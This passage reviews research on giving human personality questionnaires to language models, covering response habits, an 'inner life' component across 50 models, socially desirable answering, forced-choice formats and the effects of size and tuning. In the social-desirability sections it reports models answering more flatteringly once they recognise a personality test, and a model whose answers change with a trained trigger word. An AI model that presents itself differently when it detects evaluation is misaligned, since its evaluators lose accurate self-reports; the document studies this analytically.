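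Their test uses the raw answers, before anyone flips the reverse-keyed items. For each respondent, take the average answer to the ordinary items and the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones. A trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and a preference for high or low numbers moves both the same way. If $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the trait across respondents and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the habit, the covariance of the two averages is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. From the correlation $\rho$ between the averages, one can then calculate the habit's share of the variance:

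$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, $\rho$ was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, so the habit's share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the models' correlations were still positive, between .55 and .74.

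The models in this sample therefore differed in how they answered, though they varied little in the traits. The habit also differs from simple acquiescence, because some models favored high numbers and others low ones. Meyer and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that post-training causes the habit, but they tested no base models.

Whether such a habit could merge four traits depends on what share of the items are reverse-keyed. If that share is $p$, the trait score equals the trait plus $(1 - 2p)$ times the habit. Suppose the habit makes up 85% of the variance and is the same for every trait, and the traits themselves are unrelated. The scores then correlate at 0 when half the items are reverse-keyed, at .67 when a fifth are, and at .85 when none are, which is still somewhat below .92. A pool of models with stronger answering habits than these 56 could reach .92, as could one in which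 the favourable traits also rise together. Neuroticism helps to distinguish a preference for high numbers from a tendency to give favourable answers. On an inventory with few reverse-keyed items, the first raises neuroticism along with the other traits, while the second lowers it.

Meyer and colleagues also found that models' answers to different items agree little once the habit cancels out. They used 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, which would normally count as good evidence of a trait. On those balanced between forward- and reverse-keyed items, the average fell to about zero, while people's answers still correlated clearly. Proprietary models had weaker habits than open-weight ones, so the problem may be smaller for the most capable systems.

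A near-zero average on balanced scales is equally consistent with models having no such traits and with models all having them at almost the same level. Giving similar models more questionnaires can't show which is true. Researchers would need to test models that differ in a known trait by a known amount, such as copies of one model trained to be more or less agreeable.

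## Answers from 50 models to 45 questionnaires

The Big Five may be the wrong traits for telling models apart. In *The Pinocchio Dimension*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 assistant models 45 questionnaires written for people. Without assuming any particular traits, they looked for the dimension that accounts for most of the differences in the answers. The 1,411 items cover personality (including the BFI-2), anxiety, control of emotions, inner speech, empathy, political attitudes and well-being. The researchers conclude that models differ mainly in how readily they claim to have an inner life.

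### From 1,411 items to one component

Each item went to the model in a separate prompt, and the model answered with a number. There were three versions of the prompt:

- The neutral version said only that the model was completing a psychometric questionnaire.
- The "LLM-analog" version asked the model to answer about whatever in its own functioning corresponds to the state in the item.
- The human-simulation version asked for the answer a typical person would give.

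The main analysis used the neutral answers. For each questionnaire, Plisiecki and colleagues ran a factor analysis and kept each model's score on the first factor. For questionnaires with at least as many items as there were models, they used principal components instead. This gave a table of 50 models by 45 scores. They filled the gaps with zeros, gave every column the same variance and ran a principal component analysis on the whole table.

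The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. In a table of random numbers this size, the first would explain about 8%. Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 correlate with the first component above .50 in absolute value. These are some of the items most strongly linked to it:

| Item | Correlation with the component |
|---|---|
| "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" | .82 |
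| "I consider the people I work with to be my friends" | .81 |
| "I am confused about how I feel" | .80 |
| "I usually remain calm without getting frustrated" (shortened) | −.65 |
| "I usually get pretty 'worked up'" (about something unpleasant to come; shortened) | −.76 |
| "How I dress is important to me" | −.82 |

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component's positive end as felt experience and its negative end as outward reactions, such as acting on impulse or being energised by a reward. They call it the Pinocchio Axis, after the puppet who wanted to be a real boy.

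### The evidence for an "inner life" component

The first evidence comes from the wording of the items. Plisiecki and colleagues turned each item into a vector based on its words and looked for the direction that best predicted its loading on its questionnaire's first factor. Words such as "crying", "trembling" and "nausea" are at one end of this direction, and "permitted", "comply" and "reasonable" are at the other. But the wording explained only 3.7% of the variance in loadings, partly because the sign of a factor is arbitrary, so a loading of .7 in one questionnaire can mean the same as −.7 in another. In a revised version, they avoid this problem by using each item's correlation with the overall component instead.

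The second piece of evidence is how much less the models disagree when they answer as a typical person. For each item $i$, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated

$$\pi_i = \frac{\text{variance across models, neutral prompt}}{\text{variance across models, human-simulation prompt}}$$

Suppose five models rate "I hear an inner voice" 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 for themselves and 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 for a typical person. The variances are 3.2 and 0.4, so the ratio is 8. Plisiecki and colleagues reason that models agree on what people are like but differ in whether they use the language of feelings to describe themselves. A high ratio would then mean that the item requires the respondent to claim an experience.

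Plisiecki and colleagues gave each model a second score, the average of its standardized neutral answers, with more weight on high-ratio items. This score correlated with the first component at .864. The correlation is weaker evidence than it would be if the scores were independent, because both come from the same neutral answers, as the revised version acknowledges. The second score also doesn't reverse any answers. "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" and "Feels little sympathy for others" each have a ratio of about 13, so a model that gives high numbers to both gets a high score, even though they describe opposite traits. This resembles the answering habit that Meyer and colleagues measured. Plisiecki and colleagues reply that the high-scoring models stand out on high-ratio items in particular, which a general habit of agreeing would not predict.

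The ratio is also an imperfect measure of whether an item concerns experience. The human-simulation prompt gives the models a common target by asking for an average person's answer, and it reduced the variance of a typical item by about 61%. One of the three items with the highest ratios is "Is curious about many different things", which a chatbot could agree with without claiming any feelings.

The revised version adds human judgments. Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, rated 300 items from 1 to 7 on six qualities, and 289 of the items could be matched to correlations with the component. With all six ratings in one regression, the standardized weights were:

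| Rating | Weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | .233 | .054 to .413 |
| Observable behavior | −.093 | −.257 to .072 |
| Beliefs about others or the world | .036 | −.126 to .199 |
| Dependence on human life | −.011 | −.127 to .106 |
| Pleasantness | .033 | −.119 to .184 |
| Social desirability | −.406 | −.653 to −.159 |

Inner-life content matters, but social desirability has the larger weight. Models high on the component tend to agree with items that make the respondent look bad, so "willingness to admit faults" would describe the component almost as well. Together the six ratings explain only 22.1% of the variance in the item correlations. The students also hardly agreed on how much an item depends on human life, such as having a body or a romantic partner (Krippendorff's α of .10, where 1 is full agreement). The regression therefore can't rule out that models differ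 mainly in how they handle questions that don't apply to them.

### Scales that run backwards

The negative end of the component is probably largely an artifact of how the questionnaires number their answers. On most of them a high number means agreement, but on some, such as the Psychological Well-Being Scales, 1 means "strongly agree". Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in a July follow-up, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, and found that this difference in numbering had put items with nearly the same meaning at opposite ends of a dimension. The direction of a questionnaire's scale correlated at .54 with its items' loadings on the second component. After they recoded every answer so that a high number meant agreement, the correlation fell to .05.

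The first component's list of strongest items seems to have the same problem, though the follow-up doesn't discuss it. Nine of the ten most negative items come from the Psychological Well-Being Scales and the BIS/BAS, a set of scales that measures reactions to threat and reward. The published BIS/BAS is also numbered backwards, from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the models were given that version, those at the positive end of the component were *agreeing* that they get worked up and act on impulse, just as they agreed that their emotions overwhelm them. The contrast between inner experience and outward reaction then mostly disappears. The models' scores on the component don't change, because reversing a column only reverses its loading.

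This also shows that the component isn't just a preference for high numbers, since that would give the backwards items positive correlations too. It could still be a habit of agreeing. In the follow-up's reanalysis, the axis closest to the original component correlated at .89 with a measure of acquiescence. The two are very hard to separate because agreement counts towards the axis on 226 of the 240 items that clearly mark it. The "remain calm" item is one of the few that help separate them. Its scale runs in the usual direction, but models at the positive end tend to disagree with it, which a pure habit of agreeing would not produce.

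The follow-up's strongest evidence for a real difference in self-description is the comparison between prompts. On distress items, the 12 lowest-scoring models agreed at .07 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they answered as themselves and at .41 when they simulated a person. The 12 highest-scoring models scored nearly the same both times (.54 and .55). Some of the low group's rise is expected because the researchers picked those models for their low scores when answering as themselves. But these models can evidently produce human-like answers about distress, and they give different ones when describing themselves.

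The high group may be answering as people by default. The neutral prompt doesn't mention that the respondent is an AI, and Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that it leaves models free to adopt a human persona. Direct questions seem to make them less likely to do so. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) found that small language models consistently deny being sentient while attributing consciousness to humans. Agreeing with "I am tense" on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model would claim to be conscious if asked.

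### Does one score per questionnaire favor a large component?

In the follow-up, Plisiecki and colleagues analysed 1,308 individual items from the same models, and the first component explained 19.2% of the variance instead of 47.1%.

Both figures can describe the same answers. Suppose 19% of the variance in each item comes from a general dimension, 20% from something specific to its questionnaire, and 61% from noise and the item's own content. With 45 questionnaires of 30 items each, the first component of the item table explains about 19.5% of the variance. Averaging the 30 items in each questionnaire shrinks the 61% to about 2%, so the general dimension accounts for 19 of the remaining 41 points of variance. The first component of the score table then explains about 47.5%.

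The first component explains 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores but only about 19% of the variance in answers to individual items. Much of the remaining item variance is noise. When the models got the same item twice, their two answers correlated at only about .53. If roughly half of the item variance is repeatable, the first component explains a little over a third of that half. Averaging out this noise is legitimate, and psychologists do it whenever they score a scale, but the 47.1% is easy to misread as the share of all the differences between models' answers.

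The procedure also discards every factor after the first within each questionnaire, which is harder to defend. The BFI-2 measures five traits and the HEXACO inventory measures six, but each contributes only one number per model, so the Big Five could hardly emerge from the resulting table. The finding that the main dimension isn't a familiar trait is therefore partly a result of the method, though the item-level analysis, which has no such restriction, also found no Big Five trait among its leading components.

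Missing answers cause a smaller problem. A model that left any item unanswered drops out of the analysis of that questionnaire, which left four of the 45 tables with few models. Only two models completed every item of COPE, a questionnaire about coping with stress, and nine completed the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. With two respondents, any two items on which they differ correlate at 1 or −1, so every such item gets a perfect loading whatever it measures. With nine respondents and 39 items, random answers would typically give loadings of around .5. These inflated loadings weaken the word-vector analysis in the first version, which treats them like any other loadings.

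The questionnaires with scores from only a few models probably don't inflate the component's 47.1% share. If COPE is included with 48 of its 50 scores set to zero, its correlation with the component is a tenth of the distance between the other two models on that component, measured in standard deviations. A distance of 3 gives a correlation of .30. By similar arithmetic, the anxiety inventory's correlation could reach only about .42 if its nine models are typical. Leaving out both questionnaires would raise the component's share to roughly 49%.

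The first component's content is less certain than its size. When the follow-up randomly split the 50 models into halves, the congruence between the halves' first components averaged .77. This is below the usual cut-off for even fair similarity, but with 25 models in each half it still suggests some repeatable structure. Congruence was .48 for the second component and .21 for the third.

### Why this differs from human personality

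Nearly everyone accepts that they have moods, so people do not differ mainly in whether they claim to have experiences. Some do report little inner speech or mental imagery, and several of the 45 questionnaires measure this. A person who gives "I am tense" the lowest rating reports feeling relaxed, but the same rating from a model could mean either that it is relaxed or that it can't be tense. Both count as low anxiety on the questionnaire.

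The correlations also differ in direction from those in humans. The general factor in humans groups favorable traits together, so distress tends to go with less warmth. Among the models, items about overwhelming emotions and about being friends with one's colleagues both correlate with the component at about .8. The follow-up separates the component into two dimensions, one for distress, loss of control and flaws, and the other for warmth, absorption and meaning, which correlated at .13 across the 50 models. The comparison is rough because no human sample took all 45 questionnaires, but it doesn't suggest the human pattern.

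Plisiecki and colleagues point out that this affects every comparison of models on personality tests. A high score on neuroticism or openness may partly reflect how readily the model describes itself in terms of feelings. Like a habit of agreeing, this readiness could make unrelated traits correlate. For example, neuroticism and openness could correlate positively in models, although their correlation in people is slightly negative.

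### Does post-training cause it?

Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers create these differences in post-training, where some train their models to deny having feelings and others allow them to claim feelings. As evidence, they note that closely related models can differ widely. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro are nearly 12 units apart, while the full range across all 50 models is about 19 units.

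This evidence is weaker than it first seems. The sample has no base models, and outsiders don't know everything that differs between two commercial variants. If a developer's policy on claims of experience determined the score, its models should score close together, but OpenAI's seven models cover most of the range. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the relevant choices belong to individual training runs, which fits the data but would fit almost any pattern. The prompt can matter as much as the variant. After adjusting for the difference in spread, switching from the neutral to the LLM-analog prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 12.1 units and lowered GPT-4o's by 11.7, so training didn't give either model a fixed position on the scale.

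The follow-up tested the hypothesis more directly on 67 open-weight models, in base and post-trained versions, using a new 48-item questionnaire. After post-training, the warmth-and-meaning score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The distress score rose by only .04 on average, with large changes in both directions. Some of the difference between versions may come from the prompt format, since the base models got a plain prompt that allowed only numbers and most of the post-trained models got a chat prompt.

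In the base models, the two groups of items did not separate, and both loaded above .80 on a single general factor. However, these models' answers were noisy, and adjusting for acquiescence removed about half of the correlation between the two scores. Even before post-training, then, models seem to differ along a broad dimension of agreement with such items. Post-training apparently increases claims of warmth and weakens their link to claims of distress.

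## Socially desirable answers and how they inflate trait correlations

Socially desirable answers distort trait scores more than a habit of agreeing, whose effect cancels out on a balanced scale. A respondent who wants to look good rates "I worry about things" low and "I keep my cool" high. Both answers lower the neuroticism score, so balancing the items doesn't remove the distortion.

### A shared component in otherwise unrelated traits

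Suppose two traits, $t_1$ and $t_2$, are unrelated across a pool of models, and each has a variance of 1. Each model also has its own level of desirability, $d$, with variance $v$, which adds to both scores:

$$s_1 = t_1 + d, \qquad s_2 = t_2 + d$$

The scores have only $d$ in common, so their covariance is $v$. Each score has variance $1 + v$, so they correlate at

$$r = \frac{v}{1+v}$$

If the models vary as much in desirability as in each trait (a variance ratio of $v = 1$), two unrelated traits correlate at .5. The correlations of .92 or more among four traits in Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models require $v$ to be at least 11.5, which means the standard deviation of desirability would have to be at least about 3.4 times that of either trait. Assuming some real correlation between the traits doesn't lower the required $v$ much. If the real correlation is $r_0$, the observed correlation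 is $(r_0 + v)/(1 + v)$, and starting from the human average of .31 still requires $v = 7.6$.

However, because the component enters every trait equally, the formula predicts that all five traits should merge (with neuroticism reversed), but only four did. With $v = 11.5$, the remaining trait would correlate with the others at .54 even if $d$ affected it only a fifth as strongly. So if desirability explains the collapse, it must affect some traits much more than others.

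### Scores that improve when the questionnaire is recognizable

The best-known evidence that language models give desirable answers is from models that are now old. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to eight models and varied how many items appeared in one prompt. Each batch went into a new conversation, so the model never saw its earlier answers. These are GPT-4's average scores on the 1-to-5 scale:

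| | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Salecha and colleagues think that GPT-4 gave more socially desirable answers because seeing several items together revealed that it was taking a personality test. Shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Even with a single item in the prompt, telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. This is more direct evidence, because a longer prompt or a mixture of items can't explain the shift.

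They also rewrote the questionnaire so that agreeing with any item lowered the trait score, for example by adding negations. GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations. A growing tendency to agree with items would have lowered the four favorable traits on this version, so something else produced the remaining shift. When agreeing with any item raised the trait score, the shift was 1.15, about the same as on the original questionnaire, which mixed both kinds of item. If agreement explained the difference between the two rewritten versions, the original's shift should have been between theirs. It wasn't, so the negations themselves probably weakened the effect. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

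Newer and larger models shifted more. When the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, Llama 2 shifted by 0.18 human standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98, though both had 70 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 shifted by 0.48 and GPT-4 by 1.06, while Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 0.29 and the larger Opus by 0.62. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, and Haiku's small shift suggests that a model can recognize a test without changing its answers much.

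The eight shifts also give a rough estimate of $v$. Their standard deviation is about 0.32, so $v$ is about 0.10 in human units. If models differed in each trait as much as people do, this component would make unrelated traits correlate at .09. If they differed half as much, the correlation would be .29, and if they differed a tenth as much, .91. This estimate includes only the desirability bias that appears when more items are added, and a model may answer a single item favorably too. Still, a moderate bias can largely determine the correlations when models are otherwise nearly identical, as Zierahn and colleagues' results suggest they are.

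Later work supports the direction of the effect more clearly than its growth with model size. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four OpenAI models to answer four health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, presenting all the items together instead of one at a time made the answers healthier. GPT-4o mini's depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. The larger GPT-4o shifted less than GPT-4o mini on both depression and anxiety. On an alcohol questionnaire, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw all the items.

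Part of this shift may not be bias. For anxiety, depression and lifestyle, answers to isolated items described someone much less healthy than the average person in large population surveys, while answers to full questionnaires came closer to that average. The models may simulate an ordinary person better when the prompt shows what the questions are about. O'Malley also notes that a clinical-looking prompt may elicit a more formal register, and that models may answer single items near the middle of the scale. That tendency toward middle answers could also explain why most of GPT-4's single-item scores in Salecha and colleagues' experiment were close to 3.

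Newer models still score favorably on most traits. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave GPT-5 the Big Five Inventory 20 times. Its averages were more favorable than the human averages by about 1.6 human standard deviations on conscientiousness, 1.1 on both openness and neuroticism, and 0.8 on agreeableness. Its extraversion score was almost the same as the human average (3.10 against 3.18).

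### Thirty pairs of equally desirable statements

Psychologists' standard way to prevent self-flattering answers is to make respondents choose between two statements that look equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built such a questionnaire for language models and compared it with ordinary ratings.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each of 100 Big Five statements would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. As a check on their judgment, they also rated 100 trait adjectives, and these ratings correlated with human norms at .95. An optimization program then selected 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matching desirability as closely as possible. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points. For example, "Respect others" (9.00) is paired with "Remain calm under pressure" (9.00), and "Cut others to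 pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02). The respondent marks on a seven-point scale which statement describes them better, and by how much. In the ordinary version, the respondent rates the same 60 statements one at a time.

Okada and colleagues had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic take both versions as 50 invented people. They drew each persona's trait levels at random, using the human correlations from van der Linden and colleagues, and turned those levels into descriptions such as "extremely" or "a bit" tidy. Each persona answered under two instructions, one to be honest and the other to make a really good impression.

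Okada and colleagues estimated trait levels with item response theory, which models how likely each answer is at each level of a trait. For an ordinary rating $Y$ of a statement, the model is

$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\theta - \kappa_k)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $a$ is how strongly the statement reflects the trait, and $\kappa_k$ is the threshold for giving an answer of at least $k$. A statement that almost everyone endorses has low thresholds, so agreeing with it raises the estimate of $\theta$ only a little. A related model treats each choice between paired statements as a comparison of $a\theta$ for the right and left statements, $a_R\theta_R - a_L\theta_L$.

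They measured faking as the average change in the personas' estimated trait levels between the honest and good-impression instructions, divided by the standard deviation of those changes. With ordinary ratings, every model shifted in the favorable direction on every trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 were significant. These effect sizes aren't comparable with those of Salecha and colleagues, which are scaled by the variation between people.

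With the pairs, the personas' estimated trait levels correlated less strongly with the assigned levels than under ordinary ratings, but the correlation stayed at .50 or above for most models. Okada and colleagues call .50 acceptable and .70 strong. The comparison slightly disadvantages the pairs, which gave 30 answers per persona instead of 60.

The good-impression instruction is a direct command, so a large shift under it partly measures how well a model follows instructions. The "honest" answers are also given as the persona. The experiment shows that the pairs make it hard to fake a better persona, but it doesn't measure how much social desirability affects a model's answers about itself.

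### What forced choice does to trait correlations

Asking a large pool of models to choose between pairs of equally desirable statements would probably not show whether the human correlations reappear once desirability is removed. This format also removes real differences in how good the models are overall.

Someone who is moderately kind, tidy, calm, sociable and curious and someone who is extremely so on all five may both say that "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" fit them about equally well, and likewise for every other pair of statements. In Okada and colleagues' model, raising every favorable trait by $c$ changes the comparison by $c(a_R - a_L)$, where $a_R$ and $a_L$ are how strongly the two statements reflect their traits. The change is zero when these are equal. The answers therefore reveal the relative strengths of a person's traits (more kind than tidy, say) but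 very little about their overall level.

With simple scoring, this loss is complete, because each respondent has a fixed number of points to distribute and the trait scores always add up to the same total. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. As *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* explains, the scores of a test with $k$ traits must then correlate at $-1/(k-1)$ on average. For five traits that is −.25, whatever the true correlations are. If the five favorable traits all truly correlate at $r$, subtracting each respondent's own average from their scores leaves a variance of $(1-r)(k-1)/k$ and a covariance of $-(1-r)/k$, so $r$ cancels out of the new correlation. People, whose traits correlate at .31 on average, and a pool of models whose traits all correlate at .92 would both yield −.25.

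Item response theory is supposed to remove the ipsativity of forced-choice scores, but it needs pairs in which a favorable statement competes with an unfavorable one, such as "Respect others" against "Shirk my duties", and those pairs are easy to fake. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, simulated questionnaires without such pairs and found that the estimated trait levels stayed partly ipsative even with 30 traits. They also cite an earlier simulation in which the estimated correlations between traits were considerably biased.

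Okada and colleagues' inventory only appears to avoid the problem. In 12 of its 30 pairs, one statement counts towards its trait and the other counts against its own, but all 12 involve neuroticism. If neuroticism is scored as emotional stability instead, each of these pairs contains two desirable or two undesirable statements, and no mixed pairs remain. Schulte and colleagues warn that renaming a trait in this way moves the problem without solving it.

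The good-impression instruction moved all five traits in the favorable direction, the kind of change matched pairs are least sensitive to. This affects how to interpret the drop from 45 significant shifts to 4, because matched pairs would probably have shown almost as little change if the model had been playing a person who really was better on every trait.

It also changes how to read the recovery of the personas. If the pairs captured the shape of each profile perfectly but lost its level completely, the estimated and assigned trait levels would still correlate at $\sqrt{(1-.31)(1-1/5)}$, or about .74, given human-like trait correlations averaging .31. A correlation of .50 or more could therefore occur even if the level were lost completely. Among respondents whose traits all correlate at .92, the same calculation gives .25, so matched pairs would miss most of what distinguishes these respondents.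 Okada and colleagues make no claim about trait correlations, and their scoring assumes, before the answers are taken into account, that the five traits are independent.

### A habit of self-presentation or a trained character?

Whether to remove the component $d$ depends on what it is. It may be a habit of giving flattering answers to recognizable tests, which would explain the high correlations. But developers also train assistants to be kind, careful and even-tempered, and some probably do so more thoroughly than others. If $d$ comes from this training, a model that rates itself highly on all these traits is roughly right, and $d$ is a real general evaluative factor on which assistants differ. The equation and the correlation of .92 are the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

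*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, the revised analysis of 50 models and 45 questionnaires, found that the main component correlated at .91 in absolute value with scores from the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which psychologists designed to detect flattering self-descriptions. This is weaker evidence for socially desirable answering than it seems, because the component correlated even more strongly with questionnaires on empathy (.95) and mindfulness (.94).

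Simulated people provide better evidence that part of the general factor doesn't come from a model's own character. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models used in place of survey respondents, compared generated answers with those of 100 real people. The generated items correlated at .36 on average (the median across 47 sets of answers), compared with .25 for the real people, and the largest dimension explained 49% of the variance instead of 33%. When one model plays every respondent, its own good behavior can't explain the excess. It could still come from stereotypes about people, a habit of agreeing, or socially desirable answering.

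However, changing how morally good a model is does move several traits at once. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model that had learned to associate an invented word with unsafe training data. The model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy without the word in its instructions, and near the top of the scale on all three with it. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell and neuroticism rose, as a good-versus-bad factor predicts, but extraversion also rose and openness hardly changed. The three traits that moved as predicted make up Stability in the human hierarchy, so the result fits a real factor that covers some desirable traits but not all of them. These scores still come from multiple-choice answers, and a model can give villainous answers on a test without acting on them.

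Extraversion often does not follow the socially desirable pattern. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models in openness (by about 1.5 standard deviations) and agreeableness (0.5), and lower in neuroticism (1), with no significant change in extraversion or conscientiousness. *MTI* (2026), which scores behavior instead of self-descriptions, compared one base model with its assistant version and found large changes on three of four temperament axes and almost none in sociality. A single pair of models is weak evidence, but both results are consistent with GPT-5's average extraversion and suggest that training an assistant to be good does not raise every trait that people find attractive.

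Several tests could separate the habit from the character:

- Hide the test. If the factor is a response to recognizable questionnaires, it should shrink when each item arrives alone and disguised. Meyer and colleagues asked every item in a fresh conversation, and their 56 models clustered near the midpoint of each trait. This fits the habit explanation, but models may also just give uninformative answers to isolated items.
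- Use statements that are neither good nor bad. If kindness and tidiness still correlate across models on neutral items, flattery can't be the reason. Such items are hard to find for the traits that matter most. In Okada and colleagues' inventory, "Don't talk a lot" scores 4.98 on the nine-point desirability scale, but no statement about conscientiousness or neuroticism comes within two points of the middle.
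- Look at behavior outside questionnaires. A model with a high general score should be kinder, more careful and calmer in ordinary conversations if the factor is real. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, make this kind of comparison, and as their title suggests, it goes badly for the questionnaires.

Comparing base models with their assistant versions would not settle the question, because post-training could teach a model both to behave well and to describe itself favorably.

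## Whether model size, family or post-training makes the structure more human

Nearly all the models that failed to reproduce human trait structure while playing personas date from 2023 and 2024, and they may have failed because they were too small or too crudely trained. The main evidence for this comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, found that personality tests work better on larger models and on instruction-tuned models, meaning those post-trained to follow requests. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

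### Eighteen models and four tests

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each model rated 419 items: a 300-item Big Five inventory (the IPIP-NEO), the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 scales on related matters such as aggression and creativity. The prompts combined 50 PersonaChat profiles with five lead-in phrases and five wordings of the response scale, which gives 1,250 sets of answers per model. The researchers then applied four tests:

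- Reliability: the items of a scale have to agree with one another, with Cronbach's α and two similar indices at .70 or higher.
- Convergent validity: the two inventories' scores for the same trait have to correlate at .60 or higher.
- Discriminant validity: that correlation has to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least .40 on average.
- Criterion validity: each trait has to correlate with related scales at least as strongly as it does in people. Agreeableness, for instance, should go with low aggression.

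The table shows convergent and discriminant validity for some of the models. The last column roughly estimates how strongly different traits correlate after correction for measurement error. It is the average correlation between different traits (the first column minus the second) divided by the convergent correlation. The human average is .31.

| | Convergent correlation | Gap to other traits | Estimated overlap between traits |
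|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, base | .05 | −.24 | – |
| Flan-PaLM 8B, tuned | .69 | .23 | .67 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B, tuned | .87 | .41 | .53 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B, tuned | .90 | .51 | .43 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | .00 | −.02 | – |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, tuned | .59 | .15 | .75 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B, tuned | .82 | .29 | .65 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, tuned | .82 | .39 | .52 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | .04 | .01 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, tuned | .80 | .40 | .50 |
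| GPT-4o mini, tuned | .81 | .38 | .53 |
| GPT-4o, tuned | .90 | .48 | .47 |

Tuning makes the biggest difference. In all 30 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version (six pairs, five traits each), the tuned version had the stronger convergent correlation, and the base models' correlations were near zero at every size. Among tuned models in the two families with three sizes, the gap widened with size and the overlap between traits shrank towards the human figure, though it stayed well above it. Criterion validity was also higher in tuned models but followed size less closely. For example, conscientiousness correlated more strongly with valuing achievement in Llama 2-Chat 7B (.51) than in the larger Llama 2-Chat models.

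The base version of PaLM had poor α values, ranging from −.55 to .67. A negative α means that a scale's items correlate negatively on average, even after the reverse-keyed items are flipped. The other two reliability indices depend less on the direction of the correlations, and their values were all .92 or higher, so the items were strongly related but partly in the wrong direction. The preference for high or low numbers that Meyer and colleagues found in tuned models would produce this pattern. If that is the explanation, at least one model showed this preference before any instruction tuning.

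### Passing the tests without recovering five factors

A model can pass all four tests without having a human-like trait structure. The discriminant test requires only a gap of .40, so a model with convergent correlations of .90 would pass even if every pair of different traits correlated at .50. The model would also pass regardless of which traits correlated most, for example extraversion and conscientiousness instead of agreeableness and conscientiousness. The criterion test accepts correlations that exceed the human ones as well as those that match them. The two inventories contain similarly worded items about the same things, so a model that tracks the meaning of the items would get a high convergent correlation from that alone.

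Recovering the factor structure is harder, because several hundred items have to fall into the right groups without the researcher assigning them beforehand. Serapio-García and colleagues considered conventional factor analysis inappropriate for their data for three reasons. They were not building a new test, each of their 50 profiles appears 25 times with different wording, and they thought the check unnecessary for scores that had already passed the other four. The third reason is fair for judging whether a score is useful, but it doesn't help show whether the traits relate to each other as people's do. The second reason is sound, but it also makes their correlations less certain, because they rest on 50 different characters. With 50 independent respondents, a correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about .02 to .53.

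They ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 13 models with suitable data, extracting five factors and counting how many IPIP-NEO items loaded at .30 or more on the expected one. More than 72% did for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Mixtral's share was low even though it had the top rating for reliability and criterion validity and just met the threshold for discriminant validity. The order of the models still fits a size effect. But 72% is hard to judge without the same percentage for people, whose items don't all load as intended either.

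The factors also matched the trait scores unevenly. Serapio-García and colleagues report strong correlations on average (.71 for GPT-4o), but the correlation between the extraversion factor and the extraversion score was only .41 for GPT-4o and .19 for Llama 2-Chat 70B.

### Size trends in later studies

Later persona studies support a modest improvement. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered "3" to most items when it played PersonaChat characters, whereas the spread of GPT-4's answers closely matched people's. But the five-factor model fitted GPT-4's answers no better than GPT-3.5's, so GPT-4's trait structure was no more human.

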